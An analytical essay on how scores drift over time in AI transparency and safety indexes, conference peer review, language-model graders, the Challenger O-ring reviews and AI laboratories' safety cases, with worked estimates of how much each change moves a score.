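Two public scorecards of AI companies have had enough editions for readers to track a company over time. Academics at Stanford and other American universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, produces the AI Safety Index by asking a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. Average scores fell in the Transparency Index's December 2025 edition and in the Safety Index's July 2026 edition. For both editions, the organisers also changed some criteria and added companies.

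### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks, like the ones behind chatbots. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, such as whether a developer discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The index team does all the scoring. In 2025, two team members independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 judgements and discussed the rest.

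| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Who compiled the evidence | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 100 | 10 | Index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | The same 100 | 14 | Companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 13 | Companies (7), index team (6) | 40.69 | 95 |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, although the indicators stayed the same. In 2023 the index team searched for public information itself, then let companies contest their scores. In 2024 it asked each company for a report covering every indicator, and companies could include facts they had never published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies gave such new information for an average of 16.6 indicators each. If each of these earned a point,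 the average without them would have been about 41, which is 4 points higher than in 2023.

Much of the 2024 rise was a real gain in transparency, because the team published the reports and anybody could read them. But the companies disclosed these facts in response to a questionnaire, so the 2024 scores partly measure how willing they were to answer it. Some of the other points may have come from documents that the team had overlooked in 2023, when they were already public. When the team tried an AI agent as a second searcher in 2025, the agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company.

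Some points were also too easy to earn. Under the old wording, a developer could get one for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation".

### The 17-point fall in 2025

Wan and colleagues present the fall from 58 to 40.69 as a reversal of the previous year's progress. They also note that the indicators, companies and reporting methods had changed, and they compare the companies that appear in both editions. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much these companies and the others each contributed to the fall.

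*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, includes four new companies. It gives DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The scores of all 13 companies add up to 529. The nine that were not new account for 443 of those points, an average of 49.2.

These nine companies averaged about 55 in 2024, three points below the published average, because the five companies that later left the index had scored higher. The nine companies' scores therefore fell by only 5 or 6 points on average, mostly because Mistral lost 37 points and Anthropic lost 5.

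| What lowered the average | Points |
|---|---|
| Five higher-scoring companies left | About 3 |
| Four low-scoring companies joined | 8.5 |
| Anthropic and Mistral scored lower | 4.7 |
| The other seven returning companies scored lower | About 1 |

Anthropic and Mistral are in a separate row because they wrote their own reports in 2024, but the team had to compile the evidence for them in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, compared with 25 for those that didn't. On 59% of the indicators covering data, labour and computing, only company-written reports earned any points.

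Not all of this gap is due to who wrote the report, since a company that declines to write one is probably more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that a company can meet only by publishing something the team could find for itself, such as the model's code. Companies with their own reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the gap in overall scores, which suggests that writing the report raises a company's score a good deal. Companies also gain by commenting on the team's first scores, which rose by an average of 9.7 points in the final version, mainly because companies had supplied corrections and further information.

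The seven companies that wrote reports in both years offer the closest like-for-like comparison. Their average fell by only one or two points, but individual scores changed so much that an industry-wide average describes the companies poorly. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. Amazon, Google and AI21 Labs each lost fewer than 10.

Even these seven companies were scored on different indicators in the two years. The team made some indicators stricter, so a company now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for, and to publish code and prompts if it wants credit for an evaluation that outsiders can repeat. The team also made some easier. It asks only for the five largest sources of each kind of data, and it generally awards a point to a company that lacks some information but names the supplier who has it. More than half the indicators are new,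 and companies have had less time to start disclosing what they cover. The changes probably lowered scores overall, in which case a company whose score fell by one or two points could still have improved.

IBM's score rose to 95, the highest in any edition, perhaps partly because it knew exactly what the scorers wanted to see. In 2025 the team gave companies an example of a good answer for every indicator, and IBM followed the examples' format almost throughout. This isn't gaming if the answers are true and informative, and IBM disclosed six things that no other company did.

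### Disclosures that companies withdrew

Nine indicators are the same in all three editions. Wan and colleagues use them to compare what companies wrote from year to year, but do not calculate a separate score from them. Such a score for the nine returning companies would be based on 81 yes-or-no judgements per edition, so losing eight points would lower it by about 10 percentage points. The nine indicators are also unlikely to be representative, since they are the ones the team saw no need to change.

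The companies' own disclosures are better evidence of lost transparency. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and it gave figures for computing, energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these for its new model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. In 2024 it also described in detail how it warns, suspends and bans users who break its rules, but the document for its 2025 model has little on enforcement. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it wanted to prevent in Llama 2, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

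Some of the losses are less clear. Meta used to disclose that it had 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for training. In 2025 it named the type of chip and reported 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial reduction, although the chip-hours arguably give outsiders a better idea of what the training cost. Mistral lost a point because the index rates each company's flagship model, and its flagship changed from one that anybody could download to one that only Mistral can run. The old model's files are still available, but outsiders have less access to the newer one.

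Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted submitted reports, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. The team contacted a somewhat different group in 2025, but Anthropic and Mistral also stopped submitting, and changes in the wording of indicators cannot explain that.

Between 11 and 12 of the 17 points therefore come from the change of companies and don't show that any company became more secretive. The other 5 or 6 come from a mix of companies withdrawing information, new indicators and missing reports, which can't be separated using the published scores. The withdrawals do show that several leading developers disclosed less about particular subjects than they had a year earlier. To estimate the overall loss, the team could score the 2024 and 2025 reports on the same indicators, but there would be gaps whichever year's indicators it used,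 because companies answered only the questions they received that year.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers read a file of evidence on each company and give it a letter grade in each of six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Within a domain, reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters rather than adding up yes-or-no answers. The institute converts the grades into numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 2.0 for a C, averages them across reviewers to get domain scores, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential.

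The Future of Life Institute lists four editions of its AI Safety Index, the latest from July 2026. The panel had seven members in November 2024, six in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and seven in July 2026. The number of companies rose by one each time, from six to nine. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two on current harms. One covers serious incidents and how the company responded to them, and the other covers military use.

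The December scores in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The last column shows for which of the two editions each company answered the institute's survey. The survey supplements the public evidence.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | Both |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Both |
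| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | Both |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | July 2026 only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | Both |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | Neither |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | December 2025 only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Neither |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 (F) | | No |

The average fell from 1.56 to 1.27. Without Mistral, the newcomer, it would have fallen to 1.39, so Mistral accounts for two-fifths of the drop.

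An overall score can stay steady while many of its component grades change. Anthropic's total hardly changed, but its letter grades rose in four of the six domains and fell in the other two. Its grade for safety frameworks rose even though reviewers criticised the company for weakening its commitment to pause development.

### The case for comparing editions

The institute has kept the indicators "largely stable" and argues that this lets readers follow each company's progress. Its survey has also changed little, and six of the seven reviewers in July 2026 had also served in December. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so a company's grade should not depend on how well its competitors do.

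This argument is reasonable for large changes such as xAI's, but much weaker for OpenAI, which went from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. If seven reviewers grade every company in every domain, and the institute replaces one of them with somebody who grades 0.7 points lower, every company's average falls by 0.1 (0.7 / 7), which is more than any of the top three lost.

Two of the eight reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, left after December, and Robert Trager joined. If the two who left had graded OpenAI 0.12 points higher than the other six did, and Trager graded it like those six, the change in reviewers would have lowered OpenAI's score by 0.12 × 2/8, or 0.03. The score could therefore have dropped by that much without any reviewer changing their mind or OpenAI doing anything differently.

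The calculation is a simplification. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so each has more influence on the domains they do grade. If only three people grade a domain and one is replaced by someone 0.7 points stricter, that domain's score falls by 0.23 and the overall score by 0.04.

The two new indicators could also have moved OpenAI's score by more than 0.03. If a reviewer weights all nine indicators of current harm equally, and a company scores two points lower on the new ones than on the other seven, its domain grade falls by 2 × 2/9, or 0.44, and its overall score by 0.07. OpenAI's grade in this domain rose from C− to C, but it might have risen further without the new indicators. Since reviewers choose their own weights, nobody can recalculate the score without the two new indicators.

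Reviewers may also have begun to expect more under the same indicators. The six risk assessment indicators did not change, but six of the eight returning companies received a lower letter grade in that domain. Google DeepMind's grade stayed the same and Meta's rose. Companies may have tested their newer systems less thoroughly, or the panel may have become stricter. Reviewers may also have thought that testing as thorough as before was inadequate for more capable systems.

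New material in the evidence files could have raised reviewers' expectations. For the July edition, the institute added summaries of new laws in California, New York and Illinois to the existing material on European rules. It told reviewers that the summaries were context and did not set thresholds for grades. Still, a reviewer might be less impressed by a practice after learning that a law will soon require it.

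The changes in Meta's and xAI's ranks illustrate how much depends on what companies submit. Meta did not answer the survey in December but did in July, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered in December but not in July, and fell from fourth to seventh. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers can supply evidence for other domains, such as whistleblower protection. But the survey probably does not fully explain these changes. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and DeepSeek, which answered neither survey, lost even more than xAI. The companies in fourth to eighth place were also within 0.19 points of one another in December, so small changes could easily reorder them.

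The institute acknowledges several of these problems. It relies mainly on public information that companies control, and says this makes it hard to distinguish poor safety practice from poor disclosure. It cannot verify companies' claims independently. It also concedes that reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgement, and that letting experts choose the weights makes full consistency between reviewers and domains harder to achieve. These limits matter more when interpreting a change of a few hundredths of a point than when ranking companies whose scores are far apart.

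The institute can check for drift more easily than most, because it published the evidence files that the July panel used. It could ask the next panel to re-mark some of them. The check would be imperfect because reviewers would recognise the companies, but it would still give readers some idea of whether a difference of 0.1 is worth discussing.

### Forecasting questions that resolve on a grade

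On forecasting platforms, people estimate the probability of future events, and the platform scores their estimates once the outcome is known. Every question needs a rule for deciding, or "resolving", the outcome. A company's published grade can serve this purpose because it is public and comes from a third party, but forecasters then have to predict what the panel and its procedure will produce as well as what the company will do.

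In the July 2026 AI Safety Index report, OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the discussion of the results. If someone had asked in early 2026 whether OpenAI would get at least a C+ in the next index, those who said yes and those who said no could both have claimed to be right. The scorecard seems more reliable, since all its overall grades fit a rule that a company gets the highest grade whose value its score has reached, and a C+ requires 2.3.

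The cut-off would be a problem even without this inconsistency. If OpenAI's practices stay the same, and changes in the panel and procedure move its score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.1, its starting score of 2.28 gives it a 42% chance of reaching 2.30 in the next edition. If its practices improve enough to add 0.1 points, the chance rises to 79%. If the panel also becomes 0.1 points stricter, the chance drops back to 42%, but a forecaster who foresaw only the improvement would still estimate 79%.

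The standard deviation of 0.1 is only an assumption. The top three companies' scores changed by less than that between the last two editions, and most of the others changed by more.

Careful wording can remove some of this uncertainty. For example, a question could read:

*Will OpenAI's overall score be 2.30 or higher in the main scorecard of the first AI Safety Index that the Future of Life Institute publishes after July 2026? The score at first publication counts, even if the institute corrects it later. The question is void if no new edition appears before July 2027, if the new edition does not rate OpenAI, or if it drops more than three of the 37 indicators used in July 2026 or adds more than three.*

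This wording specifies the edition, the criteria, the cut-off and the part of the report that counts. The rule for companies that leave the index could apply to DeepSeek, which the next edition may not rate. The institute kept DeepSeek in the July edition for "one additional iteration" although its models no longer met the usual standard for inclusion.

The question's wording does not require the same reviewers to return. A question writer could require at least five of the seven to do so, but every extra condition makes it more likely that the question will be voided and the forecasters' work wasted. For example, a rule against major changes in the indicators would have voided any question on the 2025 transparency index, because only nine indicators stayed the same.

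Questions about average scores should specify the companies. The average transparency score fell clearly in 2025, mostly because the index included different companies, so a question about the nine returning companies would have been better. Questions about the transparency index could also name particular indicators, because each is a separate yes-or-no judgement. Questions about the AI Safety Index cannot, because its reviewers grade whole domains.

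Forecasters also have to consider changes outside the index, such as the European law that now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expect this law to raise transparency scores from the 2026 edition onwards, and they aligned their 2025 indicators with the official template for these summaries. The rise would reflect real disclosure, but the team could offset it in the average score by making other indicators stricter.

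It is often better to ask about the underlying fact than about the grade. A question about whether OpenAI will name the provider of computing power for its next flagship model depends very little on a panel's standards. But it covers only a small part of what people mean by transparency, and a company could name its provider in one sentence while withdrawing more important information elsewhere. Several such questions, on different subjects and with the same deadline, would give a fuller picture without depending on a grade.

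## Panel review of AI safety research

Much research on AI safety goes to machine-learning conferences, where volunteer reviewers score the papers and the organisers accept about a quarter. Grant panels score proposed work. Researchers may also rate how much a whole research agenda has progressed since the previous year.

Conferences are the most open about their scores. ICLR publishes the reviews of every paper, but two other large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, normally publish only those of accepted papers (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*). An average of the public scores at NeurIPS or ICML therefore leaves out most of the low scores.

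The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million from governments, charities and companies. The institute publishes the criteria for the first stage, in which applicants send a short expression of interest. Under the 2025 timetable in the institute's *The Alignment Project*, shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their full application with a "research sponsor". If sponsors learn from each round what the panel likes, full applications will score higher even when the ideas are no better. This doesn't affect first-stage scores, which are given before sponsors get involved.

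Ratings of a research agenda's progress can easily fall while the research advances. A team may rate its progress 6 out of 10, discover an unforeseen obstacle, and give a rating of 5 a year later, although it now knows more. Asking the team to re-rate last year's position with today's knowledge would show how its standard has changed.

The studies below cover conferences and language models used as graders. None tracks a grant panel or an agenda rating across rounds, so they can't show whether the standards of either have drifted.

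### The NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the results. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment to test whether the conference's growth had made its decisions more arbitrary, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two years.

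| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The 2021 figure counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers. Either way, the disagreement rate shows no clear change, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

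In both experiments the two committees came from the same year, so these rates cannot reveal a drift that all reviewers shared. To detect one, the 2021 committees would have had to review some papers from 2014. The acceptance rate cannot reveal it either. It was close to a quarter in both years, and if a conference always accepts about the same share of papers, its standard for acceptance rises and falls with the quality of the submissions.

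Cortes and Lawrence also split the 2014 scores, which were on a ten-point scale, into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's personal opinion of this paper

The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. The second, general leniency, accounted for only 9% of the variation, and the third, personal opinion, for 46%. The chairs adjusted for strict and lenient reviewers, but this leaves most of the disagreement in place. In 2021, the other committee accepted about 15% of the papers that one committee had rejected. An author whose rejected paper is accepted a year later therefore has little reason to conclude that the paper or the reviewers have changed.

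### Scales that change between years

Conferences also change their scales. NeurIPS used a ten-point scale in 2014 and a six-point scale in 2025. ICML went from five points in 2025 to six in 2026. ICLR's scale ran from 1 to 10 in 2025, but for its 2027 conference it runs from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). A score of 3, which was close to the bottom of the old ICLR scale, is on the accept side of the new one.

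Rescaling ICLR's old and new review scores does not make them comparable. In 2024 and 2025, reviews without detectable AI assistance gave papers of the same kind an average of 5.1, which is 46% of the way from 1 to 10. The first reviews for 2027 average about 2.1, or 35% of the way from 1 to 4. These figures do not establish a sharp fall in ratings, because the old scale had uneven steps (reviewers could only choose 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10) and the older figures are final scores, which some reviewers had changed after reading the authors' replies. ICLR could have measured the effect of the new scale by giving a random half of its reviewers the old form for one year.

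### Reviews written with AI

Reviewers increasingly use large language models to help write their reviews. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 27% of reviews at ICLR 2025 contained substantial AI-written text, almost twice the previous year's share. If such reviews are more generous, scores could rise from year to year as they become more common.

An early study, *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), compared reviews of the same paper at ICLR 2024. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4% of pairs. Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison for 10,945 papers from 2024 and 2025. For papers written without AI, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.24 points higher on the ten-point scale than human reviews did. The gap was 0.4 to 0.5 points for weak papers and close to zero for good ones.

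AI-assisted reviews would raise a conference's average score only slightly. If their share rises by 13 percentage points and their scores are 0.24 points higher, the average rises by 0.03. The increase would be much larger if reviewers left the whole job to a model. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, review ICLR papers by itself, it gave almost all of them between 6 and 7. It scored the papers written without AI an average of 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers had.

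Reviewers who use AI may be more generous anyway, perhaps because they are in a hurry. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026 that avoids this problem. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a total ban on language models. Others could use them to understand a paper and polish their text, but not to judge the paper. Among 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the average difference in score was 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6 (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071).

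This is good evidence that the choice between these two policies hardly affects scores, but weaker evidence about the effect of AI assistance itself, because many reviewers ignored the ban. A program that detects AI-written text classed 48% of reviews as human-written in the group with the ban and 35% in the other group, so the ban changed how only about 13% of reviews were written. If the ban affected scores in no other way, a half-point effect from using AI would have appeared in the trial as 0.5 × 0.13, or 0.065 points, which is still inside the interval. The trial also did not test letting a model do the judging, which both policies prohibited.

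### When the grader is a language model

Some panels now use language models as reviewers. The AAAI 2026 conference gave every main-track paper an AI-generated review alongside the human ones (Guo, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, 2026). Safety evaluations also use models as graders, for example to decide which of a system's answers are harmful. Companies replace these models every few months, and a new grader can make a system appear safer than before even though its answers haven't changed.

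Guo had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027 before the conference had decided on them. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 62% of them on the accept side, while Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, scored only 10% there. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% to 15% between two Gemini models. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison. Running the same version twice on about two dozen papers changed the verdict on one to five of them, so chance cannot explain falls this large.

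Telling both Claude versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers did not narrow the gap between them. On a smaller set, the gap grew to 79 percentage points.

To find where the gap comes from, Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and had each version rate the remaining text. Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer one's lowered the share of papers rated on the accept side by 35 percentage points, averaged over the two scorers. The newer version lists more than twice as many weaknesses per paper, and another model judged 83% of them to be supported by the paper, close to the older version's 87%. Part of the new strictness may therefore come from more thorough reading, but the newer scores are not necessarily right. On a set of 57 papers, the older version put 58% on the accept side and the newer one 14%, while human reviewers of nearly the same set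 put 30% there.

The two versions agreed much more closely on which papers were stronger. Their rankings of the 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, so the change would do less harm to a panel that uses only the order than to one with a fixed pass mark. Guo's study is a single-author preprint, and its tests of whether the models' rankings predict ICLR's decisions can't be run until the conference announces those decisions on 16 December 2026.

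Newer models are not always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave research proposals derived from conference papers to older and newer versions of three models that anyone can download. They describe a grader as

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b)

where each z is the grader's assessment of one criterion, each w is the weight it gives that criterion, b is its general leniency and g converts the total into a score. An update can change any of these, and each change needs a different response.

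| What changes | What the panel sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency (b) | All scores shift and the order stays | Convert new scores to the old scale |
| Weights (w) | Proposals change places | Score the old proposals again |
| Conversion (g) becomes flat | Nearly all scores are the same | Keep the new version out of use |

The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was stricter on a set of test cases, but on ordinary proposals the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. A funder that switched to it to pick the top 30% would have replaced 59% of its selection. The average score had moved by less than half a standard deviation, which was little indication of how much the selection would change.

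The usual statistics for checking a grader can also miss a change in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark school essays. On the Brazilian essays, marked from 0 to 1,000, the models' correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. All five version changes in the study shifted severity, by up to 133 points.

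### Prompts, rubrics and fixed test cases

Changing the prompt can also change how strictly a model grades. Guo's prompt instructed the models not to inflate or deflate scores, because most submissions are not accepted. Removing that sentence raised the share of papers on the accept side by 8 to 21 percentage points. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking rubric without changing its meaning, the order of the models from strict to lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. Organisers should therefore treat even minor rewording of a prompt between rounds as a change of reviewer.

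When the grader is a model, re-marking is easy enough to do continuously. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests a method in which the organisers keep sending the grader anchor cases that people have already marked. If its marks for these cases shift, the grader has changed. The method detected an unannounced version change in all 60 trial runs. When a stricter grading prompt made the system being graded seem worse, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs.

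Li also tested the common practice of running an ordinary significance test every time a new mark arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each test adds another chance of a false positive.

A few anchor cases are enough to catch a large shift. In Sunkavalli's study, four of the five version changes could be detected with 20 essays, while detecting the smallest change took about 100.

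### Why a fixed version is not enough

The simplest protection is to keep using the same model version with the same prompt. This isn't always possible, since the provider of one of Sunkavalli's 12 models withdrew access partway through the study. Even when it is, a fixed grader only applies the same standard each time. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, distinguish reliability (getting the same result again) from validity (measuring the intended quality), and argue that research on language-model graders has concentrated on reliability.

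Guo's results include examples of reliable but uninformative marking. Two GPT models gave reject-side scores in 34 of their 40 reviews of papers that had won awards at major conferences. Keeping either model would preserve a standard that barely distinguishes excellent papers from ordinary ones.

The work can also change in ways that a fixed grader rewards. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language-model reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by language models and 49% of papers written by people. At those rates, if the share of model-written papers in a field grew from 10% to 40%, overall acceptance would rise from 52% to 61% with no improvement in either kind of paper. The rise would be deserved if the model-written papers were better, but the scores alone can't show whether they were.

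Old papers can be a poor test for a newer AI grader because its training data may include their review outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 named the first author of each of 27 already-decided ICLR submissions from the titles alone, with no mistakes. A panel that uses old proposals as anchor cases should prefer ones that were never public.

People who know a piece of research well can provide an outside check. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering, but they drew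 conclusions from small or artificial datasets and did not abandon failing approaches.

The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and there were only two papers. But AI reviewers that the agents consulted along the way had raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own reviews had never recommended acceptance, so the AI reviewers were not too lenient in these two cases.

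Repeating the exercise with newer agents would not by itself measure progress, because new papers would have different authors with different standards. A rating could rise from 2 to 4 because the new author is more generous. Kirgis and colleagues could ask the same authors to grade an old and a new attempt side by side, without telling them which is which.

### Checking a grant panel for drift

To check whether its standards have drifted, a grant panel can re-mark a random sample of last round's proposals. The sample should include rejected proposals, because funded ones alone would make the panel look stricter than it is. For a programme like the Alignment Project, expressions of interest are better to re-mark than full proposals, because applicants write them without a sponsor's help.

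A panel can use the NeurIPS figures to estimate roughly how many proposals it needs to score twice to measure drift. Suppose three reviewers score each proposal out of ten in each round, and their personal opinions vary as much as those of NeurIPS reviewers did in 2014. The difference between a proposal's two average scores then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 1.27/3), or 0.92 points. With 30 proposals, the panel could estimate its drift to within about ±0.34 points. This would take 90 extra reviews. The estimate would include any effect of changes in the panel's membership.

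An idea that was new last year may be routine now, so reviewers may rightly give it a lower mark for originality. Marks for the soundness of the method should change less, so they are a better basis for comparison. Reviewers may also have heard how the funded projects turned out. If they lower their marks for the funded proposals but not the rejected ones, disappointing results are a more likely reason than a stricter standard.

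Zhang and Yang propose that a panel using a language model test each new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of proposals, some sound and some with known flaws. The panel first checks whether the scores still vary, then whether the ranking has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version, and finally whether scores have risen or fallen overall. Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data. Their test cases also exaggerated the change in Gemma, so a panel should include ordinary proposals as well.

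To find out whether the panel funds the right work, the funder has to compare scores with later results, since re-marking cannot show this. Cortes and Lawrence compared the review scores of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 with their citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, scores and citations were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). Among the rejected papers that they could trace to other outlets, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of the difference may arise because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. Citations also measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether it is correct.

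A funder's money also affects the results. A funded project may succeed because of the grant, while an equally good rejected one never starts. The funder could choose at random among proposals close to the cut-off, then follow both those it funds and those it rejects. This would show what difference the money makes for borderline proposals, but not whether the panel's top marks are deserved.

Later results could in principle also reveal drift. If projects with a score of 7 succeed less often in the third round than in the first, the panel has probably become more lenient. But suppose 10 of 20 such projects succeeded in the first round and 6 of 20 in the third. The success rate fell by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 30 points, so the panel could not tell whether anything had changed.

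In AI safety, many of the results that matter most are also years away. For example, nobody can fully test a method for controlling systems far more capable than today's until such systems exist. Until then, a panel can check whether a project's findings were reproduced by others and held for the next generation of models. It can also ask reviewers to predict these outcomes when they score a proposal, then compare the predictions with what happened a year or two later. However, if the panel favours proposals whose results it can check quickly, it will fund fewer of the long-term projects that the field may need most.

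## Safety cases and laboratories' own risk thresholds

Before every Space Shuttle flight, NASA and its contractors formally reviewed whether it was safe to launch. Each review was in effect a pass-or-fail rating. Records show how the standard for passing loosened over about four years.

### O-rings on the Space Shuttle

The Shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers expected no gas to reach the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. The damage recurred on later flights, and reviewers came to treat it as an acceptable risk. In July 1985 NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launching, then waived the constraint for every flight that followed. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed on Challenger, and all seven people on board died.

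The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he found that the criteria in flight reviews "often develop a gradually decreasing strictness". On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage was three times as deep, so NASA spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint.

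He also objected to treating earlier flights as proof of safety. Challenger's last flight was the Shuttle's 25th. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, as some engineers estimated, 24 safe flights in a row would happen 79% of the time. At 1 in 25, they would still happen 38% of the time. NASA's managers had put the risk at 1 in 100,000, which 24 flights could not confirm.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, nobody knowingly broke the rules. Engineers analysed an unexpected result, judged it acceptable and recorded that judgement, and the next review started from the new baseline. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that she attributed to culture what was an exercise of power. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against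 flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them after NASA complained. Perrow's view fits that night better, but Vaughan's explains more of the preceding years, when engineers themselves had approved flights with eroded O-rings.

Normalization of deviance is also easier to recognise after an accident than before one. People who run complex machines accept many anomalies that turn out to be harmless, and could not operate the machines otherwise. A reviewer can at least ask whether anyone has explained why an anomaly is harmless, or has only argued that nothing has gone wrong yet.

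### Claim, argument and evidence

AI laboratories face a similar decision with every new model, and some now record it in a safety case. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

In an invented example, a laboratory claims that its model is safe to use internally because it can't replace a research engineer. The argument is that a model that could replace one would complete at least half of a set of tasks that take an engineer a week. The evidence is a test in which the model completed 14 of 40 tasks, or 35%. The next model completes 22 of 40, or 55%, so the argument no longer supports the claim. The laboratory can stop, or it can change the case in one of four places.

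| Part of the case | Change | A possible good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 60% instead of 50% | Models at 50% have turned out to need constant help |
| Test | A new set of harder tasks | The old tasks had leaked into the training data |
| Reading of the result | Five successes thrown out, leaving 17 of 35 (49%) | The model had found those answers online |
| Acceptable risk | Use above the threshold, with monitoring | Monitoring has improved |

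Each reason could be true, but all four changes let the model pass. A laboratory that looks for such reasons only when a model fails will find more of them than one that looks after every evaluation. Drift can also make a safety case stricter. A laboratory that adds tasks after every incident may hold back a model that is safer than its predecessor.

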